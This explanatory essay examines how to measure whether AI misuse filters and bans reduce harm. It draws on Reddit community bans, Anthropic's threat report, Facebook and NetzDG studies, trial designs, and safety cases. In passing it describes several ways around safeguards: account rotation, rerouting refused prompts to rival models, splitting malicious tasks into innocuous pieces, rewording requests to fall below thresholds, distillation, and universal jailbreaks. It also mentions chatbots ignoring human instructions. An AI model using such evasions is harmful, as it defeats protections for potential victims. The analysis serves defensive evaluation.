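(Two of the falls exceed 100% because r/Incels was growing quickly. The researchers measured the drop from where the trend was heading, which was well above the earlier average.)

Posts per user rose because the most active members were the ones who moved. The researchers found 8,651 people with the same username on r/The_Donald and its new site. On Reddit, these people had posted an average of 127 times, compared with 37 for all members. After the move, they typically posted about 43% less. Among 286 matched members of r/Incels, the fall was about 31%.

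The most active quarter of the matched users cut their posting to about 25% of its earlier level, while the least active quarter posted more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the move did not inflame the most dedicated users. But regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern, since people who post unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next. The overall fall in posting among matched users is better evidence.

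The remaining members of The_Donald did become more hostile on their new site. Software scored the toxicity of posts that mentioned a group's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism. The share of these posts rated toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points on The_Donald's site, or 42% of its earlier average, but did not change significantly on the Incels site.

Even so, the number of toxic posts probably fell. If The_Donald had 45% as many posts as before and each was 1.42 times as likely to be toxic, it had about 64% as many toxic posts (0.45 × 1.42). This assumes that members mentioned their targets as often as before, but they used words for those targets less. The rise in toxicity also faded to only about 0.2 points above the earlier trend by the end of the 120 days, according to the fitted lines.

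The smaller, angrier community was probably an improvement for harassment, which tends to grow with the number of abusive posts. It may not be an improvement for violence, because one attack by a radicalised member could outweigh the benefit of thousands fewer posts. The study also can't show how many people gave up, because its data can't distinguish members who lost interest from those who moved to private channels or unrelated sites. Earlier research on Reddit's 2015 bans found that members who stayed on the platform used much less hate speech afterwards.

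### Where banned Claude users went

Most of the evidence about AI users comes from individual cases. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes examples of users moving to every buffer in the table above.

Many operators used more accounts. The Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to train its own models. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool of accounts. One person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

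Other users moved between companies. When Claude refused a prompt, a reseller serving life scientists automatically sent it to a competitor's model. The reseller also regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Anthropic discovered a Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which suggests that the operator was using both companies' services.

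Bans have even less effect on software that no longer needs Claude. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not stop the system. A weapons group in Yemen had built an offline simulation toolkit before Anthropic banned the group.

Some blocked users stayed and changed how they asked. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and spread them over later sessions. The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysian voters responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same request.

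A group may use several providers because it wants different models for different jobs, not because one refused its requests. A network of fake dating apps, for example, used Claude for its conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. A group that already works with several companies can still switch quickly if one of them bans it.

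These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. Anthropic selected them because they were notable, so they don't include users who gave up after one refusal. The evidence about other companies' services also comes from Anthropic, which sees only part of what happens there.

### Why did so few cases involve the strongest models?

The threat report contains more than 40 case studies, in which people used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, which are more capable and have stronger safeguards against some kinds of misuse. This may be because the safeguards work, and one case directly supports that explanation.

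Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills to improve its own model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards made the attack less effective until Zhipu gave up on it. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu took most of what it wanted from the other company's model and used Opus mainly to grade the answers. Fable's safeguards changed Zhipu's behaviour, but much of the extraction moved to a competitor's model.

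We can't tell from one case why Fable and Mythos are absent from the others. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped the misuse | Zhipu gave up on Fable | Harmful attempts per million conversations on each model, including blocked attempts |
| People preferred cheaper or less guarded models | Many operations needed only simple text | Which models the banned accounts tried first, and whether they ever tried Fable |
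| Few people had access | Mythos is not public, and Fable came out in June | Misuse of each model by accounts that could use both, over the same weeks |
| Anthropic missed the misuse | Outside tips exposed two of the nine influence operations | Random samples and planted test cases on every model |
| Rerouting changed the record | Opus answers requests that Fable's classifiers flag | The model each user originally selected |

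Limited access is enough to explain the absence of Mythos. There was demand for unreleased models, as one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, all without success.

Fable was publicly available for at most 12 of the roughly 39 weeks that the threat report covers, and many of the operations began earlier. Its share of traffic could therefore explain the pattern even if safeguards had no effect. If misuse were equally likely on every model and Fable handled 5% of traffic over the whole period, there would be about a 40% chance that no more than one of 40 cases involved it. If Fable handled 20%, the chance would be about one in 700. The threat report gives no traffic figures by model. Its cases are also not a random sample, so even with those figures the calculation would be only a rough guide.

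Price probably matters for high-volume work such as the dating apps, whose AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. It matters less to people who use stolen access keys, because someone else pays. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys but doesn't appear to have used Fable.

Missed misuse could explain the pattern only if Anthropic's detection were worse on Fable than on its other models. There is no direct evidence of this, but people skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards may also be better at hiding misuse.

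Rerouting could distort the count even if detection were perfect. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the safeguard moves it to Opus, a weaker model. If Anthropic records only the model that answered, an operation rerouted this way would appear as misuse of Opus, even though the user had not switched models.

The pattern is weak evidence that Fable's safeguards reduced misuse. The Zhipu case is stronger because Anthropic saw Zhipu try, fail and then switch, but it shows only how one determined company responded.

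### Does displacement make filters pointless?

Critics of filters can argue that blocking a request achieves nothing if the user quickly gets the same answer elsewhere. False flags still affect honest users, and the developer can no longer monitor the person it banned. The reseller's automatic switch to a competitor's model supports this argument, since its customers didn't have to look for a substitute.

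The argument is right if everyone moves and the substitute is equally good. Otherwise, the filter prevents some harm:

share of harm prevented = 1 − (share of users who move × harm each does with the substitute, relative to the blocked model)

If 70% of blocked users move to an equally useful model, the filter prevents 30% of the harm. If the substitute is half as useful, it prevents 65%. But if those who move do 50% more harm than before, perhaps because nobody monitors the new service, total harm rises by 5%.

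How good the substitute is depends on the task. The Kenyan operator supplied the talking points and used Claude to turn them into batches of 50 tweets, which many other models could do about as well. Finding an unknown flaw in security software is much harder, and a weaker model may fail completely. Filters are therefore more likely to reduce harm when they cover tasks that only the best models can do. In one biology case, Anthropic says its classifiers confined a researcher to its weakest models and estimates that they limited Claude's contribution to mainly clerical help.

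A filter's value also depends on what other companies do. Suppose three services are equally useful to fraudsters, who move freely to any service without a filter. The first two companies to add filters prevent no harm. When the third adds one, the fraudsters have nowhere left to go and all of the harm stops. Evaluators who studied each filter separately would conclude that the first two were useless and credit the third with the entire reduction, although it works only because the other two exist.

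Openly downloadable models limit what companies can achieve together, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If users are willing to switch, filters on commercial services can prevent only the extra harm those services make possible beyond the best open model. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can narrow that gap. Anthropic says that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous capabilities without inheriting Claude's safeguards, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's campaign alone. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to oppose distillation, which helps its competitors, but the concern doesn't depend on its motives. A filter that prevents a lot of harm this year may prevent very little once an equally capable open model appears, even if it still catches the same requests.

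## How can a filter's effect be separated from what would have happened anyway?

To estimate how much harm a filter prevents, researchers need a stand-in for what would have happened without it. This can be an old incident, an earlier month, another region, a user who scored just below the threshold, or a randomly chosen group with the filter switched off. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger comparisons usually need more cooperation from the developer.

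### Replaying known incidents

The easiest method is to check whether a safeguard would have flagged failures that have already happened. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RealHarm* for chatbots that had embarrassed or damaged the companies running them. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from a public database, social media and news sites, and kept 68 that had a public record of the conversation. To count false flags, they also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the chatbot behaves properly. They then ran both sets through ten moderation tools and three general-purpose models instructed to act as moderators. The table shows some of the results.

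| | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o as a moderator | 61 | 5 |

(The false-positive rates printed in the paper are too low for the tools with many false flags. It lists 40% for LLM Guard, which is the 35 false flags divided by all 87 flags. Divided by the 68 harmless conversations, the rate is 51%.)

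Some of these tools did badly because they were looking for other kinds of content. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, and a tool that searches for hate or violence won't detect that a chatbot has invented a discount. GPT-4o had an advantage because it used the study's own list of hazards. The study also counts harm to the company that runs the chatbot, and in almost 90% of cases this was damage to its reputation.

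The larger problem is that a failure reaches the public only if the safeguards in place at the time did not stop it. Suppose a service's filter stops 900 of 1,000 harmful answers and the other 100 end up in the news. Replaying those 100 through the same filter would give a detection rate of zero, even though it stops 90% of harmful answers. A worse filter that makes different mistakes would score higher. Publicity adds another bias, because people share screenshots of a chatbot swearing at a customer, while a successful fraud leaves nothing to share. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that private incidents are missing and warn against using their collection as a quantitative benchmark.

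Like other offline tests, a replay measures only detection, but it uses more realistic cases than most test sets do. It is most useful for revealing kinds of failure that a company's safeguards don't check for.

### Comparing before and after

A developer can count harmful events before and after introducing a filter, but this is a fair test only if nothing else changed in the meantime, which is rarely true of AI. According to TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026), an analysis of nearly 700 real cases of AI misconduct found a fivefold increase from October to March. If one company's incidents grew at that rate, a monitor that prevented half of them would still leave two and a half times as many as at the start, so it would appear to have made things worse.

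A developer can reduce some of these distortions. Dividing incidents by the number of conversations removes the effect of growing use. Extending the earlier trend, as researchers did for the two banned Reddit communities, accounts for a steady rise or fall that was already under way. A developer can also track an outcome that the filter shouldn't affect. If fraud attempts fall by 20% after a fraud filter launches, but violations of unrelated rules fall by as much, the filter probably didn't cause the fall.

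None of this helps when a single event affects only the harm in question, such as the arrest of a large fraud gang the week the filter launches. Switching the filter on and off in randomly chosen weeks would help, because outside events are unlikely to coincide with every switch.

### Introducing a safeguard in some places first

In a staggered rollout, places that get the safeguard later serve as the comparison for places that get it earlier, as in the study of Chicago's police districts. An AI developer could do the same with countries or products. Suppose a fraud filter starts in ten countries in March and in ten others in June. Between February and April, confirmed fraud attempts fall from 200 to 190 in the early countries and rise from 200 to 230 in the late ones. The estimated effect is 40 fewer attempts, while a before-and-after comparison of the early countries alone would show only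 ten fewer.

The estimate assumes that, without the filter, attempts would have risen equally in both groups. This is more plausible if the developer picks the order in which countries get the filter at random than if it starts where fraud is worst. Fraudsters in one country often have victims in another, so the developer should group attempts by the offender's location, as far as it can tell. Offenders will distort the comparison if they disguise their location or move their work to countries that get the filter later.

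The best-known study linking online moderation to offline harm, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), examines whether Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, reduced attacks on refugees. The act threatened large social media companies with fines of up to €50 million for failing to promptly remove hateful posts that users had reported. It applied to the whole country at once, becoming law in October 2017, with fines taking effect in January 2018. Comparing national totals before and after would have been misleading, because attacks had already peaked in early 2016.

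Because there were no later-starting regions for comparison, the researchers compared towns by how much hateful content their residents were likely to see. They estimated this from the number of Facebook followers of the far-right party AfD per resident. If moderation prevents attacks, attacks should fall most in towns with many such followers per resident. The data covered 10,080 incidents, mostly damage to refugees' homes, in about 4,500 municipalities from 2016 to 2019.

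The paper reports that after the law, incidents fell by 1% more for each standard deviation of extra followers (roughly a typical town's distance from the average). The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The researchers transformed the counts so that small changes could be read as percentages. That works for large counts, but most towns had no incidents in a typical quarter. On the transformed scale, the change was 0.009 and the average before the law was 0.12, which is a fall of 7% or 8%, so the effect may have been larger than reported.

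This design assumes that towns with many and few followers would have followed similar trends without the law, as they had in the seven quarters before it. A general calming of right-wing areas is also unlikely to explain the result, because attacks rose in towns with many AfD voters relative to other towns. The design can't give a national total, since it would miss any effect that was equal everywhere. To estimate that total, the researchers built a synthetic control from 21 other countries and found about 250 fewer hate crimes a year.

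Two of the supporting results are weaker than they look. Tweets about refugees by the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic, but the researchers chose these users for their toxic tweets before the law, so regression to the mean would have produced some of that drop anyway. The 5% drop among AfD followers is better evidence because the researchers didn't select them by their earlier tweets. The researchers also suggest that the law made attacks harder to coordinate, since the effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for those by individuals. But group attacks were more common in the data, so the proportional effect may have been no larger. A survey found no change in attitudes toward refugees.

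The NetzDG study shows that researchers can look for the effect of moderation in police and charity records instead of counting deleted posts. It doesn't show what an automated filter would achieve, because NetzDG relied on users to report posts. An AI developer could use the same method when it adds a fraud filter for a language that its safeguards had barely covered. If the filter works, fraud losses should fall more among speakers of that language than among others.

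### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A classifier with a fixed threshold creates a natural comparison. If Facebook deletes comments that score 0.80 or more, a comment at 0.801 is almost the same as one at 0.799, but only the first is deleted. A regression discontinuity design compares what happens after comments just above the threshold with what happens after those just below it.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this to a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement. The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American users between June and August 2022. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. To estimate the effect of deletion on the person who wrote the comment, the researchers went through these steps:

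1. For each user, they found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of the deletion threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They counted how many of that user's comments Facebook hid or deleted over the next 7 to 28 days.
3. They fitted a straight line to these counts on each side of the threshold, giving the most weight to the closest scores, and measured the jump between the lines.
4. They measured the jump in the share of comments that Facebook deleted. Crossing the threshold made deletion more likely but not certain, because users could report low-scoring comments and other systems could exempt high-scoring ones. This makes the design "fuzzy".
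5. They divided the jump in later violations by the jump in deletions.

In an invented example, Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it. Users whose comments fall just below it commit an average of 0.25 violations in the following week, and users whose comments fall just above it commit 0.20. Crossing the threshold raises the deletion rate by 50 percentage points and lowers the average number of violations by 0.05, so each deletion prevents an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, violations.

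The real effect was of similar size. For users with no recent violations, a deletion prevented about 0.12 violations over the next week, compared with an average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. Over 28 days it prevented 0.19. These are running totals, so more than half of the reduction came in the first week, though the researchers call the effect long-lasting. Users also wrote 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but they seemed to have made up most of the difference by the fourth. Hiding comments had no clear effect on anyone.

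When Facebook deleted a comment by a user with a recent violation, it also suspended the user for 24 hours. OpenAI now also suspends people who seek child abuse images on ChatGPT. Facebook's combination of deletion and suspension prevented 0.28 violations over 28 days, excluding the suspension period. This result doesn't show how much the suspension added, because every user in this group whose comment was deleted was also suspended.

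In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also prevented about 0.9 later violations by other users. The study found no clear effect in longer threads, where fewer people may have seen the comment anyway.

The method fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they land on. An attacker does this by rewording a request until it scores just below the threshold and gets through. Facebook users didn't know their scores, and the researchers found no unusual cluster of comments on either side. They also repeated the analysis on users' behaviour before the comment, which a later deletion could not have changed, and found no difference between the two sides. An AI developer should use only each person's first request near the threshold, before they have learned anything from a block.

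Even a sound discontinuity study measures the effect only near the threshold, so the Facebook study doesn't show what would happen if Facebook stopped deleting the most blatant threats. Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compared deleting comments with hiding them. It also counted only later comments that Facebook's own systems caught, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways those systems missed would appear to have stopped making them.

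Discontinuity studies are also harder to use when misuse is rare. In the invented sample used earlier to estimate recall, only about 15 of the 9,500 conversations just below the threshold were harmful. A study there would mainly measure how a block affects harmless users, for example whether they leave the service. That is useful to know, but to study misuse the developer would need reviewers to identify the harmful cases on both sides of the threshold, without telling them which ones the filter had blocked.

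### Randomised holdouts

A randomised holdout leaves the filter off for a randomly chosen group while everyone else has it. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in everything except the filter, including things nobody thought to measure. The developer then compares how much harm each group causes or suffers.

Anthropic accidentally ran its contractor platforms without biological filters for eleven months, but this was not a holdout because nobody had assigned the contractors at random. A trial by the UK AI Security Institute comes closer, but it randomised other things and kept its filter on for everyone. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about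 hobbies.

To protect participants, the researchers trained a small model on about 6,300 pieces of advice that professionals had graded for harm. The model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a replacement for any it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of these replies.

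The filter kept a message from reaching 22 people, but nobody knows how many of them would have been harmed by it. Some would have ignored the advice. About three quarters of participants who discussed a personal problem said they followed the advice they got, but that doesn't mean they would have followed a particular bad suggestion. Others might have followed it and come to no harm. The count of 22 could also be too low, because it leaves out harmful replies that the filter missed. In tests, the filter was 96% accurate at separating safe advice from clearly harmful advice, but those tests left out advice given the middle grade, and the professionals often disagreed about the grades.

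Measuring harm would have required an unfiltered group, and 2,302 people would have been far too few. Over the two to three weeks after the conversation, 6% to 8% of participants in every group developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression. If the normal rate is 7% and every person who sees a harmful reply gets worse, an unrealistically pessimistic assumption, the rate without the filter would be about 7.9%. A trial would need more than 13,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

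Luettgau and colleagues did randomise a different safeguard, instructions telling GPT-4o to give advice more cautiously. The instructions made no clear difference to the number of harmful replies, and they conclude that prompting has limited impact on safety, but that is too strong a conclusion from so few cases. Even if 15 of the 22 people had been in groups without the instructions and only seven in equally large groups with them, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

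Testing with real people is still worthwhile, because a model can help them less than its test scores suggest. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that models that excel at standard tests of medical knowledge helped people make medical decisions no better than traditional methods did.

### How many accounts would a trial need?

For a rare harm, the number of accounts needed in each group is approximately

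n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share of accounts that cause harm without the filter and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance.

Suppose one account in 100,000 causes serious harm, and the filter would cut that share to one in 200,000. The sum of the two shares is 0.000015, and the square of their difference is 0.000000000025. The trial therefore needs about 4.7 million accounts in each group. On average, the group without the filter would have about 47 harmful accounts and the group with it about 24.

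A trial needs about 47 harmful accounts in the unfiltered group to detect a halving of harm, however rare the harm is. To detect a 20% fall, it needs about 353, which is why the policing trials needed roughly 350 crimes.

| Harmful accounts without the filter | Accounts per group to detect a halving | Accounts per group to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 353,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 471,000 | 3.5 million |
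| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 35 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 353 million |

These figures assume that the developer finds out about every harmful account. If it learns of only one in ten, it needs ten times as many accounts. The developer must also be equally likely to learn of harm in both groups. A filter that sends blocked users to human reviewers will uncover more misuse in the filtered group, which could hide a real benefit. The outcome data should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on the filter, such as reports from banks or a random sample of conversations from both groups.

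A trial can use fewer accounts if the developer runs the classifier on everyone and randomises only what happens after a flag. Accounts that never trigger a flag get the same treatment either way, so they only add noise. If the classifier flags 1% of accounts, and these cause 78% of the harm, the trial would need about 33,000 flagged accounts in each group to detect the same overall halving. Finding them would take 6.7 million accounts in total, compared with 9.4 million in the simple version.

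### When one person has many accounts

Randomly assigning accounts works badly if offenders have several. Suppose 100 fraudsters have 20 accounts each and commit one fraud per account every month. The developer turns on a perfect filter for a random half of the accounts. The fraudsters notice which accounts still work and move all their activity to those.

| | Filtered accounts | Unfiltered accounts | Total frauds |
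|---|---|---|---|
| Month before the trial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Month of the trial | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The developer compares 0 frauds with 2,000 and concludes that the filter eliminates fraud, although total fraud has not changed. This is contamination, in which treating one group changes what happens in the other. Contamination can also hide a real benefit. If a fraudster gives up completely after a few blocks, fraud falls in both groups, and the difference between them understates the filter's effect.

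To keep offenders from moving to unfiltered accounts, the developer can assign people instead of accounts to the trial's groups. Before the trial, the developer links accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device and puts each linked set in one group. Someone with 29 accounts, like the producer of fake news in Bangladesh, would then have the filter on all of them or none. This works only as well as the linking does, and the people with the most accounts take the most care to hide the connection. If harm in the unfiltered group rises when the trial starts, offenders are probably still moving to unfiltered accounts.

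Linking accounts also raises the number needed. If five people hold the 47 harmful accounts, the trial has closer to five independent cases than to 47, and the result could change if one person stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a holiday.

### When is it wrong to withhold a filter?

The strongest objection to a holdout is that it may lead to someone getting hurt. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason for studying thresholds instead of running an experiment, and add that malicious users could exploit the unprotected group. Unlike patients in a medical trial, the people at risk often have not agreed to take part. The victim of a phishing email, for example, has no agreement with the developer whose model wrote it.

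A developer couldn't justify switching off filters against child abuse images or biological weapons for millions of people to measure the filters' effect more precisely, because the harm they guard against is grave and can't be undone.

By contrast, when nobody knows whether a new filter against spam or mild harassment works, withholding it from some users for a month takes away an uncertain benefit and spares them its false flags. Launching it for everyone also tries an untested filter on users, and the developer learns little from it. A holdout is easiest to defend when the harm is small and reversible, the existing safeguards stay on, and someone outside the product team can stop the trial early if the group without the new filter does clearly worse.

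When a developer can't withhold the filter, it can often randomise something else:

- The threshold. Blatant requests stay blocked for everyone, and only borderline ones get different treatment.
- The response. Every offender gets a warning or a suspension, but its wording or length varies.
- The order of review, when there are more flags than reviewers can handle.

Randomising the order of review is probably the easiest experiment to justify, because the shortage of reviewers already leaves some flags waiting. Suppose 1,000 equally urgent flags arrive each day and reviewers can handle 600. If they choose the 600 at random, the developer can measure how much review reduces later violations by comparing those accounts with the other 400. Urgent threats should still be reviewed first, so the result applies only to less urgent flags.

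These alternatives compare versions of a safeguard with one another, so they can't show how much harm the whole system prevents.

### Who could run or check these studies?

Most of these studies need data that only the developer has. One of the three researchers in the Facebook study worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the outcome and the threshold came from Meta's systems. Outsiders can do some of the work alone. The UK institute recruited its own participants and built its own filter. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used public records of attacks, along with tweets they collected through Twitter's programme for academics, though the company can withdraw such access.

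Because AI conversations are private, a developer could let outside researchers run their analysis code on its servers and receive only totals. The researchers would need each conversation's score, the threshold in force at the time, the action taken and a way to link accounts. They would also need the unflagged traffic, or at least a random sample of it, because a dataset of only banned accounts would give them no one to compare the banned users with.

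Preregistration makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. Before looking at the data, the researchers publish the outcome they will measure, the comparison, the number of accounts and the end date. Without preregistration, a developer that checks 20 independent outcomes for a useless filter has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference, and could report only that one. Publishing the plan also makes it obvious if a finished trial's results are never published.

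Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

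The audits will test whether developers follow the rules, which don't require developers to measure harm. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as calling for "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so filters against ordinary fraud are mostly outside its scope. The auditor must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents.

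Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move toward making companies show that their processes "are actually operating as intended". An auditor who checks where a classifier runs might find a gap in coverage like Anthropic's before it lasts eleven months. But a monitor that operates as intended may still not reduce harm, because every banned user could open a new account.

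Developers could make the audits more informative without a change in the law. The audit covers a developer's compliance with its framework, which the developer writes itself. If a developer committed in its framework to running a preregistered trial of a safeguard each year and publishing the result, the auditor would have to report whether it did. With access to the unredacted records, the auditor could also check that the developer analysed all the accounts it had assigned to the trial and used the outcome measure it had announced beforehand.

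## Can protection against rare catastrophes be measured at all?

Trials, staggered rollouts and threshold comparisons all depend on counting harmful events. Filters for biological and chemical weapons are meant to prevent attacks so rare that most years have none, whether or not the filters work. Developers therefore estimate the protection indirectly, by measuring how much a model helps a novice, how long it takes to get past the filter and how quickly they fix its weaknesses. They argue from these measurements that the risk is low. Some of the measurements are now quite good, but estimates of how many people would attempt an attack are still mostly guesswork.

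### Why years without an attack prove little

Suppose that without filters, people using AI would carry out one catastrophic attack every 50 years on average, and that filters would halve this rate. (Both figures are invented.) If attacks happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and

chance of no attacks = e^(−attacks per year × years)

where e is about 2.718. Over ten years, the chance of no attacks is e^(−0.2), or 82%, without filters and e^(−0.1), or 90%, with them. A quiet decade is the likely result either way. Somebody who thought beforehand that the filters had a 50% chance of working this well, and otherwise did nothing, should raise that to only 52.5% afterwards.

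An attack would also leave the question open. The chance of at least one in ten years is 18% without filters and 9.5% with filters that halve the rate, so an attack should lower the same person's estimate of the probability that filters work this well from 50% to about 34%. Detecting a halving reliably takes about 47 attacks in the unfiltered period. At one attack every 50 years, that means about 2,350 years without filters and another 2,350 with them.

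Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts this limit. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's name for the stronger protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic wrote that no solid real-world statistics exist from which to calculate the risk. It instead set a qualitative goal of identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in their way.

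### Estimating the risk from its parts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer and tried to put numbers on it. They calculate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available. Their basic formula is

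expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success after spending time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates the harm with no AI model, with an unguarded model and with a guarded one. (The printed formula for the case with no model uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

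The calculation represents safeguards as lost time. If a novice needs ten weeks to make a set of requests and another ten to get them past the safeguards, the novice achieves only as much in twenty weeks with the guarded model as in ten with the unguarded one.

In this invented example, ten novices make an attempt each decade, and the safeguards double the time they need. With the unguarded model, a novice's chance of success is 0.5% after 10 weeks, 2% after 20 and 5% after 40.

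| | Eight people who spend 20 weeks | Two people who spend 40 weeks | Expected successes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.2% each | 1% each | 0.036 |
| Unguarded model | 2% each | 5% each | 0.26 |
| Guarded model | 0.5% each | 2% each | 0.08 |

The unguarded model adds 0.224 successes per decade and the guarded one adds 0.044, so the safeguards remove about 80% of the added risk.

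To measure the lost time, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests and records how long each one takes. Banning the team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells the team when it would have banned an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to open a new account after a ban.

How quickly a developer repairs failed safeguards also matters. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices needed time to make use of the unguarded model. A developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would therefore be fast enough, but one month would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few requests.

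Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. One assumption is that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. Much of the evidence listed in the safety case is "expert assessment". The model is still useful because a developer who uses it has to state each guess separately, so critics can see which ones matter.

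### Anthropic's argument in 2025

Anthropic assumes that a novice would need detailed help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such a person would need a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The company therefore set out to show that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, reduce the quality of the answers and don't last long.

In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. That is not much time for somebody planning to spend months on a weapon, though a novice would probably take longer than these skilled red-teamers. Anthropic warned that the filters it deployed were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past.

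Anthropic measured repairs by training a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks and testing it on later ones. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although testing and deploying it could take days.

From this evidence, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. How much protection that gives depends on how long a novice needs help. If a jailbreak worked on a random one day in ten, somebody who checked every day would have a 96% chance of finding one within a month. One day of help would be little use if the project needs months of advice, but it could be enough if a single long session produces a workable plan. Anthropic thinks the second possibility is less likely but says it can't be confident.

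The company also ran a preliminary uplift trial. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, into three groups of eight and asked them to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model plus a tool that applied a jailbreak for them. These are the three situations in Clymer and colleagues' model. Experts scored the unguarded group's plans significantly higher than the other groups' plans, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group. So this jailbreak got past the safeguards but apparently gave novices little useful help.

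This trial is the most direct evidence in the report on what a filter prevents, because it compares what people achieved, not just what the filter blocked. But with eight people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one and a half times the typical spread of scores within a group, so the jailbreak could have given moderate help that the trial missed. The trial also tested just one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns that others may work better.

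### What changed in later reports

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since the filters' launch. If one had been available on one day in ten, there would have been about 27 such days in those nine months, so this part of the prediction was, if anything, too pessimistic. The company also had no reports of jailbreaks for sale in private forums, though it couldn't tell whether there were none or its investigators hadn't got into the right ones. But jailbreaks that paid testers found privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped.

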